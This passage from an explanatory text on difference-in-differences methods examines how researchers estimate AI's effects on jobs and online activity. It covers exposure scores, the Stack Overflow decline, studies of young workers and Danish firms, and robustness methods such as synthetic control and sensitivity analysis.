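The subscripts indicate the cohorts. The later cohorts appear because their counties left the control group, and each weight is the cohort's share of the counties still untreated just before it joined the treated group. With these limits, researchers can use the same hybrid intervals as before. Under relative magnitudes or smoothness, the imputation and Callaway–Sant'Anna estimators also give identical hybrid intervals if researchers calculate the covariances the same way. With pooled coefficients, the intervals can differ.

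The conventional imputation estimate for the minimum-wage data is a 4.5 log point fall in teenage employment. The pooled hybrid interval includes zero even at M = 0. The cohort-by-cohort interval excludes zero at M = 0 and M = 0.5 log points a year, but not at M = 1.0. Employment in the 2007 cohort was already falling relative to its controls, while employment in the other two cohorts had been rising. The pooled analysis extends the 2007 cohort's decline into years for which that cohort has no data. Analyzing cohorts separately can therefore strengthen a finding as well as weaken it.

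The finding is still fragile. Before treatment, the cohorts' slopes changed by an average of 2.7 log points from one year to the next. Some of that change is noise, but it is several times the largest M at which the result holds. The standard errors also treat counties as independent, although minimum wages change at the state level. All 100 counties in the 2004 cohort are in one state, so nobody can estimate how much a shock to that state affected them.

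#### Coverage and precision

Liu tested both approaches on simulated data with the same cohorts and no true effect. The cohort-by-cohort hybrid intervals under the smoothness restriction had about 95% coverage throughout, even for the effect they were most likely to miss among those the restriction allowed. When the cohorts' trends had different slopes, the pooled intervals' coverage fell to 68%, and halving the noise reduced it to 23% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. When the early cohorts drifted in the opposite direction from the late one, the pooled intervals had zero coverage.

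Restricting the pooled analysis to periods that include every cohort only partly solved the problem. In a related simulation with opposite drifts, it raised coverage from about 59% to 84%.

The new method is less precise than pooling, which averages out some of the noise in each cohort's earlier coefficients. When parallel trends held, the pooled intervals were 1% to 12% shorter for the same amount of permitted bias. Pooling remains a sensible choice if the cohorts' earlier trends look alike and each cohort is small compared with the units still untreated.

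Small cohorts are a more serious problem, especially for fixed-length intervals. When Liu divided 30 treated units into 15 cohorts of two, coverage was 91% for the hybrid intervals but only 68% for the fixed-length ones, because the search for the best weights selected combinations of earlier coefficients whose noise looked small by chance.

The same thing happened with real data on community health centres in 114 US counties. The counties formed nine cohorts, one with only two counties and another with six. Conventional estimates suggested that the centres reduced annual deaths by 7 to 12 per 100,000 people. The fixed-length interval was centred on an increase of 28.8 and excluded zero when M was 0.33, but its centre fell to 2.7 when M was 0.83. The hybrid intervals were stable but included zero at every M, even M = 0. Liu therefore recommends hybrid intervals for this method, with a standard-error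 correction for small cohorts.

Relative magnitudes can also become impractical to compute, because the software has to check every combination of which earlier step was largest in each cohort. With nine cohorts and five earlier steps in each, there are 5⁹ (nearly two million) combinations, and more once the software accounts for whether each step was up or down.

These limits apply to the AI studies described earlier. The cohorts in the Cursor study are small, so their separate trends are noisy. Liu's method requires data on every unit in every period, which the customer-support study lacks because agents joined and left during the rollout. Researchers can still plot the pre-treatment trend of each cohort that is large enough, and check whether these trends differ even when the pooled trend is flat.

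## When a product reaches everyone at once

The designs described so far need one group to have the product while another goes without it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection could use it, so most countries had no group without access. Researchers instead compare occupations, tasks or websites that are more exposed to the product with less exposed ones.

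### How researchers score exposure

Several of the studies below use scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024). The scores start from O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated whether a model like itself could halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If three of an occupation's ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, the occupation's exposure is (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups (quintiles).

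These scores measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts how often people ask Anthropic's model, Claude, for help with each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which Claude helps a person do it. But this usage is measured after the release, so it may partly reflect how an occupation has changed since then.

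The choice of score can affect the result. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study in which Eckhardt and Goldschlag tried five scores. Three showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

### Only the relative effect is visible

Suppose AI lowers employment by 10% in highly exposed occupations and by 4% in less exposed ones. Comparing the two groups gives a fall of about 6%, because the comparison removes the effect common to both. If AI also raised employment by 5% in every occupation by making the economy grow, the estimate would hardly change. We therefore cannot use a comparison by exposure to determine whether AI created or destroyed jobs overall.

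Spillovers can also make the relative effect too large, for example if people who can't find work in exposed occupations take jobs in less exposed ones.

#### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) used this kind of comparison in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* to study Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, who could now ask ChatGPT instead. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics. They estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16%. In the version published in 2024, they estimated a fall of 25% within six months.

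Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, and some mathematicians found it useful. If activity on the control sites fell as a result, the estimates understate the effect. Stack Overflow also banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022 (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026). The ban was a response to ChatGPT, so any posts it prevented are part of the effect of the release, but they don't show that people were asking a chatbot instead. Data from before the ban could not separate the effect of the ban from that of people switching to a chatbot, because the ban came only five days after the release.

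Later research supports the idea that ChatGPT replaced some questions. *Beyond Code* describes a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, who found that questions fell on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit, so a general decline in online discussion is an unlikely explanation. It also cites Quinn and Gutt, who found that users of another knowledge-sharing site became less active and that the remaining questions were more complex. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) describes how Stack Overflow has declined unevenly since generative AI arrived. The original estimate applies only to the first months of ChatGPT, and mathematics forums became less suitable as a control once models improved at mathematics.

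### Parallel trends when exposure is a matter of degree

Let $D_i$ now stand for occupation $i$'s exposure, which economists call its dose, and let $Y_{i,t}(d)$ be its outcome in period $t$ if its exposure were $d$. Ordinary parallel trends says that without AI, occupations at every level of exposure would have changed as much as those with none:

$$E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = d] = E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

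This is enough to compare exposed occupations with completely unexposed ones. It is not enough to compare high exposure with low exposure, as Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021) show in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*. That comparison requires a different assumption, which they call strong parallel trends:

$$E[Y_{i,1}(d) - Y_{i,0}(0)] = E[Y_{i,1}(d) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = d]$$

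The left side is the average change if every occupation had exposure $d$. The right side is the actual average change among occupations with exposure $d$. The assumption therefore restricts how different occupations respond to AI, as well as how they would have changed without it.

Suppose employment in sales jobs, with an exposure of 0.3, and in writing jobs, with an exposure of 0.6, would each have grown by 5% without AI. AI lowers growth by 1 percentage point in sales and by 6 points in writing. Writing jobs are easier to replace, so AI would have lowered their growth by 4 points even at an exposure of 0.3. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 5 points, but raising the exposure of writing jobs from 0.3 to 0.6 accounts for only 2 of them. The other 3 points, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias, arise because AI affects writing jobs more than sales jobs at the same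 exposure.

A pre-trend test can't detect this problem. No occupation had been exposed before the release, so the earlier data contain no information about how different jobs respond to exposure. In the example, sales and writing could have moved in parallel for decades and still responded differently to the release.

Many studies multiply the exposure score by an indicator for the period after the release and estimate a single coefficient. This in effect compares occupations with above-average exposure to those with below-average exposure, giving more weight to occupations further from the average. Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 change in how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals. They compared all the affected hospitals with the unaffected ones and found an 18% rise in capital relative to labour, one and a half times the estimate from the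 usual regression.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study using exposure scores, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), examines jobs for young people with records from ADP, a US payroll company. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

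The 19% figure would overstate the loss in exposed occupations if young people moved to less exposed ones. In the extreme case, where such moves explain all the growth in less exposed occupations, the loss is 11%. Employment across the whole age group fell by only about 2%.

A second sample, starting in January 2018, gives a separate estimate for each exposure quintile. The table shows growth for 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed quintile.

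| Exposure quintile | Difference in growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | −14.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 (most exposed) | −17.9 | 3.6 |

Comparing the top quintile with the bottom one relies less on strong parallel trends, because AI can do few of the tasks in the least exposed jobs. But it also compares very different work, such as software development and cleaning. Jobs in the fourth quintile are more like those in the fifth, but comparing them would need strong parallel trends.

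The fall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs at a higher rate, which they would have done if firms had been dismissing many of them.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than estimates of AI's causal effect. To attribute the gap to AI, we would have to rule out other reasons why young people's employment in exposed occupations might have fallen behind.

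| Explanation | Differential trend it implies | Could earlier data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | A decline from spring 2022 that eases some time after rates stop rising | Partly, from the months before ChatGPT and from earlier changes in rates |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | A return to the old level, perhaps with an overshoot | Yes for the boom, but not for the size of an overshoot |
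| A decline that began before ChatGPT | The earlier downward slope continues | Yes, but not whether it would have continued |
| Disrupted education | A gradual decline in graduate jobs as the affected students start work | Barely, because many of them started work after 2022 |
| Remote work | A decline from 2020 or 2021 in jobs that people can do from home | Partly, from 2020 onwards |

#### Interest rates and a general hiring freeze

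In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the pattern better. Job advertisements in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in that quintile were in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

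They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the decline that the original study found among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software only that March, and it did not launch a version for large businesses until August.

A general hiring freeze could also explain why only young workers fell behind. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year. Nobody replaces the 22-year-olds as they turn 23, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. This makes experienced workers a poor control group for detecting a hiring freeze. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed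 occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with this explanation.

In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the latest version of the study, controlling for interest-rate sensitivity changes the estimate for the top quintile only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. But the sensitivity measure uses rate changes from before 2020, relies heavily on effects in goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from others. The control may therefore miss much of the effect of higher rates on young office workers in 2022.

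Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the size of an age group. Suppose an occupation normally hires 100 people aged 22 each year and they stay until they turn 26, so the group has 400 members. If a shock in 2022 permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, the group shrinks to 380, 360, 340 and then 320 over four years without any further shock. If hiring recovers after two years, the group stays at 360 for two more years and then grows. The continued widening is therefore evidence against a temporary freeze, but not against a lasting fall in hiring that began before ChatGPT.

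#### The pandemic boom and the earlier decline

The longer ADP sample shows large differences in trends before ChatGPT's release. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment fell back to roughly its old level by November 2022, then fell another 17 points by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a boom would explain the return to the old level but not the further fall.

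The speed of the decline gives less support to AI as the cause. The fall of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 averaged about 0.45 points a month, and the later fall of 17 points over 43 months averaged about 0.40. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line, as the smoothness restriction does when M is zero, would account for the whole later fall. The breakdown value of M̄ would also be well below 1, because the swing during the pandemic was large.

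The average slope hardly changed when ChatGPT arrived, so the argument that AI caused the later decline depends on the assumption that the earlier decline was about to stop anyway, which earlier data can't settle. The steady slope doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because a straight line is a poor model of recovery from a pandemic. Frank and colleagues (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

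Excess hiring by technology companies can't explain the gap on its own. In the sample that starts in 2021, the estimate for the top quintile is −19.3 points. It is −19.0 without computer occupations and −16.6 without technology firms.

#### Education and remote work

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result much more, roughly halving the estimate from −17.9 to −9.1 points. If students learned less during the pandemic, employers might have hired fewer of them for graduate jobs, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Among occupations where under 30% of workers have degrees, they also found a gap between the more and less exposed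 ones, so weaker graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence on remote work differs between datasets. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP data and found that the link with AI remained but the link with remote work did not. Their main estimate is −8.0 points (95% interval from about −19 to +3) when they control for interest rates, education and remote work together.

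#### Changes within firms

Some rival explanations involve shocks to a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs that lead it to cut hiring across all jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these by giving each firm a separate constant in every month, and so compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. This removes shocks that affect every job in a firm equally, but it also removes any effect AI has on the firm's hiring as a whole.

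Under this approach, the decline became significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. Companies also needed time to adopt AI, which makes a start in 2024 more plausible than one in late 2022.

However, the within-firm estimate has since become less certain. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 11.7 log points for the most exposed quintile. With improved occupation codes and data to June 2026, the same method gives a fall of 5.3 log points, which is not significant (p = 0.26). Including more small firms gives a fall of 6.8 (p = 0.03). The fourth quintile shows a larger and more stable fall of 11 to 13 log points, although it is less exposed.

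#### Automation and national data

The strongest evidence that AI reduced young people's employment is the difference between kinds of use. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed automating, supporting and total use of Claude together, young people's employment fell by 9.8% for each standard deviation of automating use, but had no significant relationship with supporting use. The link with automating use weakened steadily with age, to 0.6% for workers over 50. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the usage scores are based on conversations from 2025, and occupations with more automation may differ in other ways.

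The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. In the ADP data, employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with falls of 23.1 and 21.3 points, but different ones for education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference.

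### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

Exposure scores don't show which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of chatbot use to official Danish records of pay, hours and jobs. The late-2024 survey covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as software development, customer support and teaching. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters.

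They found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours through December 2024, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users. Adopters changed occupation more often, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to affect the average.

In Denmark, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI also fell. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or junior hiring relative to other workplaces. This suggests that the decline had a cause common to both groups, which could be something other than AI.

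Firms chose whether to encourage chatbots, so the comparison could hide a negative effect if growing firms were more likely to do so. Workers in the control workplaces also used AI. About 40% had used a chatbot at work even though their employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, and the share was almost twice as high where employers were active. The difference in use is therefore about 40 percentage points at most. If an employer's initiative affects hours only through use, ruling out an effect of 2% for the initiative rules out an effect of about 2 / 0.4 = 5% for use itself. The comparison would also miss any effect common to all firms, such as employers hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve.

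Some American studies of adopting firms reached different results. Raymond and Dillon found that the contract reviews that led firms to buy GitHub Copilot lowered technical hiring. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment. They identified adopters from job advertisements for workers with AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements reflect the use of general tools like chatbots. The Danish central bank has also studied adopting firms, using a method covered in the next section.

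The Danish and American results may also differ because of timing. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American decline first became significant within firms that year. If AI began to affect junior hiring only in 2024, the Danish records would show little of the effect.

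## Other ways to allow for different trends

HonestDiD keeps the original comparison and assesses how wrong it could be. Other methods change the comparison or describe the source of the bias, and each replaces parallel trends with a different assumption.

### Extrapolating each group's earlier path

If two groups were already on different paths, a researcher can extend each path past the rollout and compare how far each group departs from its own. Let $\hat{a}_i + \hat{b}_i t$ be the straight line that best fits unit $i$'s outcomes before the rollout. The departure from it is:

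$$\tilde{Y}_{i,t} = Y_{i,t} - (\hat{a}_i + \hat{b}_i t)$$

The new assumption is that, without the product, both groups would have departed from their linear trends by the same average amount. The groups can grow at different rates, as long as those rates would have continued. This is close to the smoothness restriction with M = 0.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used this approach at Denmark's central bank. They linked an official survey of firms' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. The treated firms first reported using AI in 2023, and the controls reported no AI use. They fitted a line to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far treated and control firms in the same detailed industry departed from their lines in the same month.

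After two years, adopters had fallen about 6% further below their earlier path than non-adopters had, and by late 2025 about 11% further. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended up roughly 15% below their path, while larger adopters stayed on theirs.

The workforce was smaller because firms hired fewer people, not because more people left. The number of staff with under two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. At adopting firms, employment fell 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in other occupations, while wages did not respond.

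#### If fast growers would have slowed down anyway

Suppose employment grew by 9% a year at adopters and 5% a year at non-adopters in 2021 and 2022. If the adopters' extra growth would have ended in 2023 with or without AI, their employment would be about 11% below its earlier trend by late 2025. Non-adopters' employment would still be on its earlier trend, so the method would show a gap of about 11% even if AI had no effect.

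More generally, let $b_T$ and $b_C$ be the two groups' earlier growth rates, and let $r$ be the share of the difference between them that would have persisted. After $k$ years, the biases are approximately:

$$\text{Extrapolation: } -(1-r)(b_T - b_C)\,k \qquad\quad \text{Ordinary difference-in-differences: } r\,(b_T - b_C)\,k$$

Extrapolation is right if all the extra growth would have continued, and the ordinary method is right if none of it would have. If half would have continued and the difference in growth was 4 points a year, then after three years the extrapolated estimate would be 6 points too low and the ordinary estimate 6 points too high. Reporting both would show how much the result depends on this choice. It could also help explain why Humlum and Vestergaard, who used ordinary difference-in-differences, found no average effect on hours in Denmark.

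A slowdown can explain the gap only if adopters had been growing faster than non-adopters, so this explanation depends on the average slopes of the fitted lines. Those slopes are estimated from two years that included the recovery from the pandemic, when some firms may have hired faster than they could sustain. Comparing firms within an industry removes a slowdown common to the industry, but not one specific to the firms that adopted AI.

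Several of the findings fit either explanation. The gap widened roughly linearly, as it would if the slopes were wrong. A firm that has finished expanding also cuts hiring without dismissing anyone. Growth is less steady in small firms, where two extra employees can mean 10% growth, so a slowdown would probably be most visible there. The strongest evidence against a general slowdown is that large adopters kept total employment on trend while shifting staff from exposed occupations to less exposed ones.

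#### Checks on the Danish result

Adopters and non-adopters followed their fitted lines almost identically before 2023, but this is weak evidence. Departures from a line fitted to 2021 and 2022 average zero and have no slope in those years, so a slope test would pass automatically, and only a bend or a brief shock could show up. It would be better to fit the lines to 2018 and 2019 and check whether future adopters fell below those lines before 2023, although the pandemic would complicate the result.

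The researchers also repeated the exercise with the same firms' annual balance sheets. The confidence band ran from about −8% to +5%, which includes both the two-year gap of 6% and zero, so the annual data are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the result.

An earlier version of the study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), presented in June, estimated a fall of about 8% over two years. The fall grew to about 14% when the researchers reweighted non-adopters to match adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and average hourly wage. This makes it less likely that differences in size or pay produced the result, but firms of the same size and pay can still have different growth prospects. The fall also appeared when the researchers gave larger firms more weight, which is surprising given the later finding that large adopters stayed on trend.

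Spillovers could make the gap between adopters and non-adopters too large. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Denmark's central bank found no clear evidence of an effect on total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggested that people who might have joined adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere. If non-adopters hired them, AI increased employment in the control group.

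Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect, because a firm's use of AI and its hiring plans probably both follow from a wider strategy. They found that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the relative decline in employment in AI-exposed industries. The rest arises because those industries contain more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms adopted AI.

### Adding a third comparison group

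Triple differences uses people who faced the same outside shock but did not get the product. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to the chat agents in one of its two offices. Phone agents in both offices work without it. The table shows changes in problems resolved per hour.

| | Office with the assistant | Other office | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Phone agents | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
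| Triple difference | | | **0.2** |

The phone agents in the first office also improved by 0.2 more than those in the second, although neither group had the assistant. Something else, such as a better manager, may have helped everyone in the first office. Triple differences subtracts this 0.2 from the original estimate of 0.4, leaving 0.2.

Write $\delta_{chat}$ for the differential trend between the offices' chat agents and $\delta_{phone}$ for the one between their phone agents. Parallel trends requires $\delta_{chat} = 0$. Triple differences requires only:

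$$\delta_{chat} = \delta_{phone}$$

This fails if a shock affects only the first office's chat agents. If many of them were recent hires still learning the job, we could not tell from the phone agents' results how fast the chat agents would have improved without the AI. It also fails if the new manager helps chat agents more than phone agents.

The assistant must not affect the third group either. If it lets chat agents take easy problems away from the phone team, the phone agents will resolve fewer problems an hour, and triple differences will wrongly add their loss to the estimated gain. The method is also less precise than ordinary difference-in-differences. If all four changes are independent and equally noisy, its standard error is about 41% larger.

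### Bracketing the treated group

Sometimes no control group has the same exposure to a shock as the treated group, but researchers can find one that is more exposed and one that is less. Roth and colleagues include using both groups among the methods that remain valid when parallel trends fails.

Suppose higher interest rates reduce hiring just as some firms adopt a coding assistant. The adopters borrow a moderate amount. Hiring falls by 2% at firms that borrow little and by 8% at firms that borrow heavily. We assume that, without the assistant, hiring at the adopters would have fallen by between 2% and 8%. If it actually fell by 10%, the assistant reduced it by between 2 and 8 percentage points.

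The method gives a range instead of a single estimate, and the range may include both positive and negative effects. If the adopters' hiring had fallen by 5%, the effect could be anywhere from −3 to +3 points. Using control groups that are more similar to each other would narrow the range but make it less certain that the treated group lies between them.

The main advantage of bracketing over the relative-magnitudes restriction is that it doesn't require the shock to resemble anything in the earlier data. But it needs a reliable ranking of the groups' exposure, and it fails if a second shock follows a different ranking. If the adopters also lost a large government contract in the same month, their hiring could have fallen by more than 8% without the assistant. Earlier data can show whether the adopters lay between the two control groups when rates last rose, but not whether another shock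 happened at the same time as the product's introduction.

### Weighting the controls

Synthetic control builds a comparison from several untreated units. The researcher chooses weights that make their average track the treated unit as closely as possible before the rollout. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. If $w_j$ is the weight on control unit $j$, the estimated effect after the rollout is:

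$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{T,t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

Suppose a treated support team and two control teams resolve these numbers of chats an hour:

| Period | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated team | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Team A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Team B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 75% A and 25% B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The weighted mix matches the treated team exactly through period 0, so the estimated effect in period 1 is 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3. Ordinary difference-in-differences with equal weights gives 0.6, because equal weights don't reflect that the treated team's earlier ups and downs mostly followed team A's.

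The assumption is that the mix would have kept matching the treated team without the product. This is plausible if common shocks, such as seasonal demand, affect some teams more than others but each team's sensitivity to them stays stable. If the mix has matched the treated team through a long series of those shocks, its average sensitivity to the next one is probably about the same as the team's. But with only three periods, the match could easily be a coincidence.

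Callaway and colleagues note that synthetic control typically needs many periods because it has to estimate a weight for each unit. Their method, which searches for whole comparison groups with similar earlier outcomes, can work with few periods. But when no single group is similar enough, a weighted mix of units, as in synthetic control, may still be.

Synthetic control fails when no weighted average of the other teams can match the treated team, for example because the treated team has always been better than all of them. Synthetic difference-in-differences allows for a permanent gap by choosing weights that make the average move in parallel with the treated team. It also weights the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict the controls' later outcomes.

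If every figure for the treated team were 1.0 higher, ordinary synthetic control could not match it. Synthetic difference-in-differences could still use the mix of 75% and 25%. The gap would be 1.0 in every earlier period and 1.3 in period 1, so the estimate would again be 0.3.

Neither version helps if the treated team gets a new bonus in the same month as the assistant. The mix reproduces the team's response to past shocks, but we can't estimate the effect of the bonus from the control teams' results. In a case like Change.org's, with only three late-release countries to choose from, the weights can do little to improve a poor set of controls.

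### How strong would an unmeasured confounder have to be?

Researchers often worry that a particular factor they cannot measure, such as merchants' plans to expand, causes trends to differ. Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, 2025) calculate how much bias such a confounder could cause. They assume that parallel trends would hold between treated and control units with the same measured characteristics and the same value of the confounder. They then assume limits on how well the confounder predicts who gets the product and how outcomes change.

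Bach and colleagues cover staggered rollouts as well as studies with two periods. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, derive a formula for the two-period case that depends only on how the confounder behaves among control units:

$$|\text{bias}| = |\text{alignment}| \times \text{trend} \times \text{selection} \times \text{scale}$$

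- *Trend*, squared, is the share of the remaining variation in the controls' changes that the confounder explains. It cannot exceed 1.
- *Selection*, squared, is the proportional increase in the treated units' average odds of treatment when the calculation includes the confounder. If it doubles the odds, selection is 1. It has no upper limit, so the researcher always has to set one.
- *Alignment* is the correlation between the confounder's effects on treatment odds and on outcome changes. It lies between −1 and 1.
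- *Scale* converts the result into the outcome's units, and researchers can estimate it from the data.

Suppose the scale for a study of merchants' log sales is 0.5. If plans to expand explain 20% of the remaining variation in sales growth, the trend term is √0.2 = 0.45. If the plans also double the average odds of adoption and are perfectly aligned, the bias is 1 × 0.45 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.22 in logs, or about 25%. The plans would have to multiply the average odds by about four and a half to produce the whole 51.6% gain that Barwick and colleagues estimated.

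#### An example with minimum wages

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to some of the minimum-wage data that Liu used. They compared counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2007 with counties where it never rose above the federal level. The estimated effect on teenage employment was −2.77% without adjustment and −3.66% after adjusting for measured characteristics, with a 95% interval for the adjusted estimate from −5.72% to −1.60%.

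The counties differed considerably in region, race, education and poverty, so the small change in the estimate may seem surprising. The formula explains it:

$$0.0089 = 0.194 \times 0.117 \times 2.548 \times 0.154$$

Selection was large, at 2.548, but the measured characteristics explained only 1.4% (0.117²) of the variation in the control counties' employment changes, and alignment was weak. A large imbalance between groups therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large bias.

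Wang and colleagues report a robustness value of 4.38%, which summarises how much confounding their result could withstand. A confounder that explains less than 4.38% of the remaining variation in both treatment odds and employment changes cannot make the estimate statistically insignificant, even if its effects on the two are perfectly aligned. If the confounder explained all the remaining variation in employment changes, explaining 0.2% of the remaining variation in treatment odds would be enough to make the estimate insignificant.

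The researchers could not tell from either number whether such a confounder was likely, so they compared it with the characteristics they could measure. A confounder as strong and as well aligned as any one of these would not overturn the result, but a perfectly aligned one as strong as region, median income or race could.

The 2006 data make the estimate less secure and the comparison with measured characteristics less reassuring. In 2006, before the increase, employment in the treated counties had already fallen by 3.8% relative to the controls, after adjustment. A bias of that size in 2007 would be larger than the estimated effect. A confounder like the measured characteristics could produce the 2006 fall only if it were as strong as region and perfectly aligned. Either something stronger than most of the measured characteristics was affecting employment, or employers had begun to respond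 before the increase.

Unlike HonestDiD, the method works even when a study has no earlier trend to examine. It fails when the measured characteristics are a poor guide to the missing one. For example, a merchant's expansion plans probably predict its growth much better than its size does. A study that assumed the plans were no more predictive than size could therefore report a robust result and still be badly biased.

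### Putting probabilities on different trends

HonestDiD gives an interval that covers every differential trend the restriction allows, however unlikely. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) instead lets researchers say how likely they think different trends are. The researcher chooses a prior probability distribution for the differential trend before and after the rollout, then updates it with the pre-rollout coefficients to get a probability distribution for the product's effect.

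Suppose a researcher thinks the steady drift between two teams is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 chats an hour per period. The earlier data give an estimate of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. The prior and the data are equally precise, so the updated estimate of the drift is halfway between them, at 0.02. If the coefficient in period 1 is 0.10, the best estimate of the effect is 0.08. Assuming parallel trends would have given 0.10, and extrapolating the full drift of 0.04 would have given 0.06.

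The updated drift has a standard deviation of 0.03 / √2 = 0.021. Ignoring sampling error in the period 1 coefficient, the effect has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.04 and 0.12. That probability is only as reliable as the prior. A researcher who started with a standard deviation of 0.01 would estimate a drift of 0.004 and an effect of 0.096 from the same data. When the earlier data are noisy, using a prior centred on zero is largely equivalent to assuming parallel trends.

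For studies with many earlier periods, Kwon and Roth propose an empirical Bayes version, which uses the earlier trends to calibrate the prior. With four years of monthly data, for example, researchers could estimate how large the steps in the gap between the groups usually are and how long they last, instead of choosing those numbers themselves. They would have to assume that later steps come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if the rollout coincides with a new kind of shock, such as the arrival of much better public chatbots.

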